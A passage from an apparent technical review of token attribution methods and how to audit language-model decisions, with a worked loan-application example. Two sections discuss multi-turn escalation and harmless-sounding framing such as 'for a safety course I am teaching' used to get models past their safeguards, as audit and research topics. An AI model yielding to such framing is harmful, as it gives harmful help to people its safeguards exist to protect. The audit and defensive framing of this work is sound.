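This correction makes every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens, with results summarised over values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency of all methods on both Llama and Mistral, but for comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other.

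Even with equal deletion, the result depends on how the model responds to zeroed embeddings, which were absent from its training. Deletion also fails when the model doesn't respond to any particular word. In Kamp and colleagues' tests with unique punctuation marks, the ordinary sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were close to zero for every method, so they couldn't reveal gradient saliency's bias toward certain positions.

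Deletion scores are especially unsuited to judging why an attribution changes after a rewording. Suppose a model gives its label only if a message contains both "refund" and "broken", and an attribution names "refund" before the rewording and "broken" afterwards. Deleting either word removes the label, so both explanations get the same comprehensiveness score. They would also get equal scores if the model had switched from relying on "refund" to relying on "broken". Someone who knew the model's rule could tell the two cases apart.

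### From planted tasks to natural text

Failures in these tests are easier to generalise than successes. If gradient times input can't find a password that the model has just repeated, we can't assume it will find the relevant clause in a contract. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about the methods that failed their test, because real auditing is harder. This argument holds only if the planted task is easier in every way that matters to the method, which isn't always clear. For instance, the longest password prompts are 99% irrelevant text, but a customer message isn't.

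Successes should be interpreted with more caution, because the planted tasks lack much of what makes natural text difficult. In the car scenario, the important information is in separate, named fields, and the rule uses at most four of them. In natural text, a complaint may state its evidence twice or spread it over a phrase such as "not what I ordered". The password test requires only retrieval. Ye and colleagues say that their puzzles favour leave-one-out by design, and that they avoided natural tasks because a model may solve those from prior knowledge without using the examples. All the models in the password, puzzle and car tests had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

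None of these experiments compares attributions for the same answer before and after a paraphrase. The car models would suit such a test, because Zhong and colleagues have released them and trained many of them on a wide range of templates. One could describe the same car in two ways, keep the pairs for which the model gives the same answer, and change each field in turn to confirm that the model responds to the same fields under both descriptions. If the attribution scores still moved to other fields, the attribution method would be wrong.

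## Using attributions to explain or audit outputs

Researchers who plant a rule in a model know what a correct attribution looks like. Auditors of a model in daily use do not. Suppose a bank uses a decoder model to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refer to staff". The model refers the application of Maria Keller, and an attribution gives "Maria" the highest score. The auditor might now make any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

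| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of scores that change under rewording |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria" mattered in this application | An attribution with a stated method and target, and little noise on reruns | None, because the claim covers one text |
| "Maria" caused the referral | A different decision when another name replaces "Maria" in this text | None, because the test doesn't use the scores |
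| The model generally relies on first names | Attributions and swaps for a sample of the bank's applications | Serious if the claim rests on one wording |
| The model ignores the applicant's sex | Many swaps, covering every cue to sex, with no change in the output | A low score in one wording is no reassurance |

With leave-one-out, the claim that "Maria" mattered here means only that removing "Maria" lowered the probability of a referral more than removing any other word did. This remains true of the original text even if a reworded application has a different top word. Noise is a bigger problem for the claim than rewording, for instance if LIME ranks another word first when rerun on the same text.

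A top attribution score does not show that the name caused the referral. Removing "Maria" might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the decision. "Caused" can also mean either that a factor was necessary, so changing it changes the decision, or that it was sufficient, so keeping it and removing the rest preserves the decision. When a text states the same evidence twice, each copy can be sufficient while neither is necessary. An auditor can test both properties by changing the input, without using attributions.

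Instability most weakens the claim that the model generally relies on first names. A single attribution covers only one wording of one application. When Zhang and colleagues tested random edits, even the most stable decoder had a flip rate of 8%.

A low score for "Maria" can't establish that the model ignores the applicant's sex. That claim covers every application, so one exception refutes it. Even within a single application, the score can mislead. If the text also contains "she", either word may be enough to reveal the applicant's sex, and leave-one-out then gives both words a score of zero even if the model uses the applicant's sex.

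### Stating what the scores explain

When a model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, even the claim that a word mattered is incomplete. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores state five things: the model quantity that the scores divide up, what stays fixed during the calculation, which part of the output the scores explain, how the model generates its output, and which tokens can receive a score.

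In one of the paper's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only the prompt can receive a score, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen uses the term self-attribution fallacy for concluding from high scores on the model's own words that the prompt did not matter. An engineer who makes this mistake about an invented fact in a summary might adjust how the model generates text, even though the cause was a misleading sentence in the source document.

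Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the absolute scores, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to the fixed markers of the chat format, much of it to the marker that opens the text. Preventing the model's own words from receiving scores also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.63. The prompt and the answer were identical in both cases, so an auditor who changed this setting between two wordings of a prompt could mistake its effect for instability.

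The choice between the logit, the log probability and the probability of the same token had a similar effect, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The lowest was between probability and log probability. With plain gradient saliency these two would give the same ranking, because

$$\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$$

and $p$ is the same for every token of the prompt. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path on which $p$ changes, so the two targets weight the steps differently.

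Some of this disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the text. The scores should add up to the change in the target, but their sum was off by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. With 200 steps, keeping the selection of blocks fixed reduced the error to 17%. Comparing the rankings from 50 and 200 steps would show how much the error affects them.

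The rankings were still useful, and did better than random rankings for 91% of the answer tokens in a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens first. But an audit of a mixture-of-experts model should record the number of steps and whether the selection of blocks could change.

### Testing one token through an API

Users of a closed model often see only its answers, which vary from run to run. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, test each token by replacing it with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. They sample many answers to the original and altered prompts and turn each answer into a vector. To account for the noise floor, they check whether answers differ more between the two prompts than between runs of the same prompt.

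With $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the answers to the original prompt, $y'_1,\dots,y'_m$ for the answers to the altered prompt and $d$ for a distance between answers, the score is the energy distance:

$$\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b}d(y_a,y'_b)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{a,b}d(y_a,y_b)-\frac1{m^2}\sum_{a,b}d(y'_a,y'_b)$$

The paper prints a similarity in place of the distance, which reverses the sign. The score tends to be positive even when the token has no effect, because the second and third sums include the distance of each answer to itself, which is zero. With 20 answers to each prompt, this raises the score by a tenth of the average distance between two answers. Interpreting the score therefore requires its p-value.

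Rauba and colleagues also state their hypothesis more simply, as a comparison of average similarities, but this version can miss an important effect. Suppose a model approves half the time when the name is "Maria" and always when it is "Mark". Two answers to the "Maria" prompt agree half the time, and so do an answer to the "Maria" prompt and an answer to the "Mark" prompt, so the averages are equal. The energy distance does detect the difference. If the distance between two answers is 0 for the same decision and 1 for different decisions, the energy distance is 0.5.

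In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a user asks for legal advice, and the answers depend most on the alleged crime. In another, the answers depend on the person's name, which should be irrelevant. The researchers reasonably say that such a result could prompt further investigation.

A token's nearest neighbour is a poor replacement in an audit for discrimination. The nearest neighbour of "Maria" may well be "Marie", so a model that treats women differently could pass the test. The method works with any replacement, so the auditor can choose the names. The method also averages p-values over a token's neighbours, which can hide a strong effect from one name. If one of five names gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average is 0.40. Reporting the result for each name separately would avoid this.

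The test also takes a lot of computation. For a 50-token prompt, with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per version, the model must generate 5,020 answers. At a 5% significance level, one would also expect two or three of the 50 tokens to look influential by chance.

Scoring larger units reduces both problems. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* describes a method that scores large parts of a text, such as sentences, before dividing the important ones further. An auditor can also test only the words that carry meaning, and replace rather than delete them so that each sentence stays intact.

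A larger unit, such as a sentence, can have a more stable score than a token if a rewording only moves credit between words inside it. But a high score for the sentence "Maria Keller is a nurse and earns 2,900 a month" does not show whether the name, occupation or income mattered. Sentence scores may be enough to find the relevant passage in a contract, but not to determine whether a protected attribute influenced the output.

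### Finding where a conversation went wrong

In a conversation, the natural large unit is a turn, or one message from the user. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after several harmless-looking messages. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a separate network, MTAG-Probe, to mark the user turns and words that led to an unsafe answer.

Most of MTAG-Probe's training labels came from intervention. The researchers replaced a turn or a shorter span with neutral text, kept the user's other messages and let the model answer again. The original text counted as strong evidence if a judge model's unsafe score fell by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if the score fell by between 0.25 and 0.40. These labels therefore record which text changed the model's behaviour. MTAG-Probe itself doesn't use the gradients or internal states of the model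 that gave the unsafe answer.

Subramanian and colleagues then replayed 182 unsafe test conversations, deleting the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest. Of the conversations that stayed unsafe when replayed without deletion, 84.3% ended in a safe answer after the deletion. Two judge models gave the same percentage, although one rated 99 of the replays without deletion unsafe and the other only 51. On conversations from another dataset, the same kind of deletion changed the verdict of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, from unsafe to safe in 50.6% of cases. Deleting random words did so in 17.7%, and deleting words from a list of suspicious terms in 7.2%.

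Paraphrasing the user turns lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 61.9 to 46.9 for choosing the right turns but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for finding the evidence spans inside a turn. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that choosing turns is more sensitive to wording than finding spans.

The drops in the two scores are not directly comparable because the scores have different baselines. A version of the network that had learned only to detect unsafe conversations, not to locate evidence, scored 58.3 for spans and 6.8 for turns. Paraphrasing removed 27% of the improvement over this version for turns and 10% for spans. The conclusion still holds, but the contrast is smaller than in the raw scores.

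Paraphrasing disrupts MTAG-Probe's selection of turns, the weaker of its two steps, but that selection accounts for most of the effect of deleting words. Deleting the highest-ranked words from the selected turns changed 48.4% of MTAG-Probe's own verdicts to safe, while deleting random words from those turns changed 44.0%.

The reason the turn score fell is less clear. MTAG-Probe may have failed to recognise the same evidence in new words. But paraphrasing can also make some messages more persuasive and others less so, which changes where the evidence lies and makes labels from the original wording out of date. Repeating the replacements on the paraphrased conversations would distinguish between these explanations. The score also uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a turn that drops from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as lost even if the ranking of the turns stays the same.

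MTAG-Probe also wrongly marked evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations written to contain alarming language, compared with 37.1% for the list of suspicious words. Language models that had to find the evidence themselves did so in 81.6% to 93.9% of these conversations. A highlighted turn is worth replaying, but only the replay can show that it caused the failure.

### Tracing a failure to harmless framing

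People sometimes get past a model's safeguards by giving a harmful request a harmless setting. For example, a request might begin with "for a safety course I am teaching". An auditor could look for the influence of such framing with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the target and passes it back through the network, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the inputs that fed it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes its conservation law, which keeps the total the same in every layer. With $\Phi_j^{\ell}$ for the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, this is

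$$\sum_j\Phi_j^{\ell}=\sum_k\Phi_k^{\ell+1}$$

The conservation law in relevance propagation fixes the total relevance passed to a neuron's inputs, but not how it is divided among them. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and two inputs, one contributing 3 and the other −1. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to the contributions gives them 3 and −1. A rule that ignores negative contributions gives them 2 and 0. Both rules obey the law, but only the first shows that an input worked against the output. *UkrMeme* (2026), which uses relevance propagation to study persuasion in Ukrainian memes, warns that the explanations depend strongly on the chosen rules and the architecture.

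Suppose a model answers a harmful request and relevance propagation puts most of the score on the words about the safety course. Under the chosen rules, those words contributed most to the chosen target. But if the target is the logit of an opening word such as "Sure", the same words might score just as high in requests that the model refuses. The high score would then not explain why the safeguard failed here.

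To show that the framing defeated the safeguard, the auditor has to remove the framing and see whether the model now refuses. It also helps to add the framing to requests the model normally refuses, and to replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length to check whether any extra text would have worked.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) used controlled rewrites of this general kind. Models could recognise violations of research integrity when asked directly, but they did not always refuse to help with the same requests. Changing how a request was presented could change the model's behaviour, which is evidence of a causal effect that requires no attribution. This evidence doesn't identify which token was responsible, since a rewrite can change many words at once.

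### Reasons that the model writes itself

A user can also ask the model which parts of the input influenced its decision. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tests such explanations in two tasks. In one, a model recommends one of 13 financial advisors to a client described by 18 features, such as age and investible assets. In the other, it rates the risk of a prompt containing three or four risky segments on a scale from 1 to 5. The models also name the three factors that influenced them most. The tests cover eight configurations of five models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

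When the models could name factors in their own words, the explanations changed greatly between repeated queries. Restricting them to a fixed list of names lowered the instability measure from 0.929 to 0.235 for advisors and from 0.858 to 0.240 for risky prompts. Part of this drop probably comes from the standardized names, since "age" and "stage of life" no longer count as different factors. Pawar and colleagues state that repeatability is not evidence that the named factors match the model's behaviour.

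To check the agreement, they measured necessity and sufficiency directly. In the advisor task, they tested a feature's necessity by replacing it with a very different value and counting how often the recommendation changed over three trials. They tested its sufficiency by keeping it, masking the other 17 features and counting how often the recommendation stayed the same. The table gives averages over the eight configurations.

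| Measure | Advisors | Risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beats a named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats a named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations' apparent advantage on risky prompts is misleading because a model is less likely to omit a stronger factor when it has fewer to choose from. For client features, an omission rate of 57.6% is far better than guessing, since a model that guessed three of 18 features would pick the three strongest only once in 816 attempts. If a prompt has only three risky segments, a model that names all three can't omit anything. With four segments, random guessing would omit a stronger factor 75% of the time. If half the prompts had four segments, guessing would give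 an omission rate of at most 37.5%, not far above the 25.8% for necessity.

In one control experiment, which is close to a test of rewording, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky segment with another expression of the same kind of risk. The risk rating changed in about 31% of trials when they replaced the segment ranked first in the model's output, 33% for the second and 31% for the third. Some replacements may have been more or less serious than the originals, and even a one-point change counted. Still, the model's ranking did not predict which segment was most sensitive to its wording. When they replaced the first-ranked segment with a strongly contrasting one, the rating changed in 71% of trials.

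In the advisor task, GPT-5.4 omitted a factor with higher sufficiency in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the factors it named did not improve steadily with more reasoning. An auditor can therefore use a self-written explanation to decide which factors to test first, but it should not replace the tests.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

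The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not state that explanations must be consistent, although Zhang and colleagues, who tested random edits, argue that it requires this. Article 13 covers the information that providers of high-risk systems owe to the organisations that use them, and requires the systems to be transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

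Neither article mentions token attributions or requires an explanation to stay the same when somebody rewords the input. Article 15 does require consistent performance, but only in the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

An explanation is still arguably not meaningful if it attributes the output to the applicant's income under one wording and to a comma under another. This interpretation of the Act supports requiring explanations to be relevant more than it supports requiring them to be identical. Identical explanations would be false if the model relied on different evidence under the two wordings. Article 86 also covers the organisation's decision. A bank employee may have rejected the application for reasons that are not in the model's input, and no attribution can describe those.

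### A worked audit

In this example with invented figures, the auditor writes 20 rewordings of Maria Keller's application, and the model refers all of them to staff. Leave-one-out ranks "Maria" first in 12 of the 20. The auditor then replaces "Maria" with "Mark" in each version, and no decision changes.

The two results are compatible. Suppose the probability of a referral is 0.93 with "Maria", 0.80 without a first name and 0.92 with "Mark". Removing "Maria" lowers the probability by 0.13, perhaps because applications without a first name are rare, but replacing it with "Mark" lowers it by only 0.01. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing the name, whereas the auditor wants to know the effect of changing a woman's name to a man's.

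In the 12 versions where the name ranked first, it had more effect on the probability of a referral than any other word did. The estimated share for other wordings of this application is 12 of 20, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78% if the rewordings are independent, which they often aren't. If the auditor wrote five versions, had a program produce four close variants of each, and the variants of each version always agreed, the evidence would amount to 3 of 5, and the interval would widen to 23% to 88%.

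The swaps show that the name "Maria" instead of "Mark" did not cause the referral in any of the 20 versions, but they did not test other names. If the model samples its answers, the auditor would also have to run each version several times.

Neither result supports a general claim about how the model treats names, because all 20 texts describe one applicant. To support that claim, an auditor needs to test many applications, preferably with more than one wording of each.

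The swaps also fall well short of showing that the model ignores sex. Even if the 20 versions were independent, finding no changes would be compatible with a true rate of up to

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%$$

at 95% confidence. To bring this limit below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 independent cases without a change. These have to be different applications, since 300 rewordings of one clear case would reveal only how the model handles that case. The swaps must also change every cue, because a text about "Mark" that still mentions maternity leave contains conflicting information.

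The auditor would learn more from each case by recording the probabilities than by recording only the decisions. Suppose the bank refers an application when the probability of a referral exceeds 0.5, and changing all the cues from male to female raises that probability by 0.04. Keller's application is far above the threshold, so the change can't affect the decision. But if 5% of the applications from men have probabilities between 0.46 and 0.50, the model approves those men and would refer women with otherwise identical applications. The audit of Keller's application alone could not find those cases, however the auditor reworded it.

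### Pooling can hide a real change

An auditor who wants a general claim will probably pool the results, which can hide differences between types of text. Suppose 12 of the 20 rewordings were formal letters and eight were casual messages, and "Maria" ranked first in all the letters and in none of the messages. The model may rely on names in letters but not in messages. That difference would be the audit's most useful finding, but the pooled figure of 60% hides it by suggesting that the name has a moderate influence everywhere.

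This is a good objection to reporting only the average, but not to testing many wordings, because nobody would have found the difference by testing only one. The auditor can keep the result for each wording and compare the groups. If style made no difference, the chance that the 12 top rankings would all fall on the 12 letters would be one in 125,970. That figure is valid only if the auditor chose the grouping before seeing the scores. If the auditor searched through many groupings first, they should check the pattern on new rewordings.

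A difference in the name's attribution scores between letters and messages does not establish that the model relies on the name differently in the two styles. To test this, the auditor can swap the name within each group and record the probabilities. If the swap changes the probability by 0.10 in letters and not at all in messages, the model's reliance on the choice of name depends on style. If the change is the same in both, the difference in scores has another source, such as how the model responds to a letter with no name in it.

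Part of the objection still stands, because a model may respond to a feature of the wording that nobody recorded, and no grouping will reveal it. A pooled figure also depends on which rewordings the auditor wrote. If 90% of the bank's customers send casual messages, and the pattern holds for them too, the name ranks first in about 10% of applications instead of the pooled 60%.
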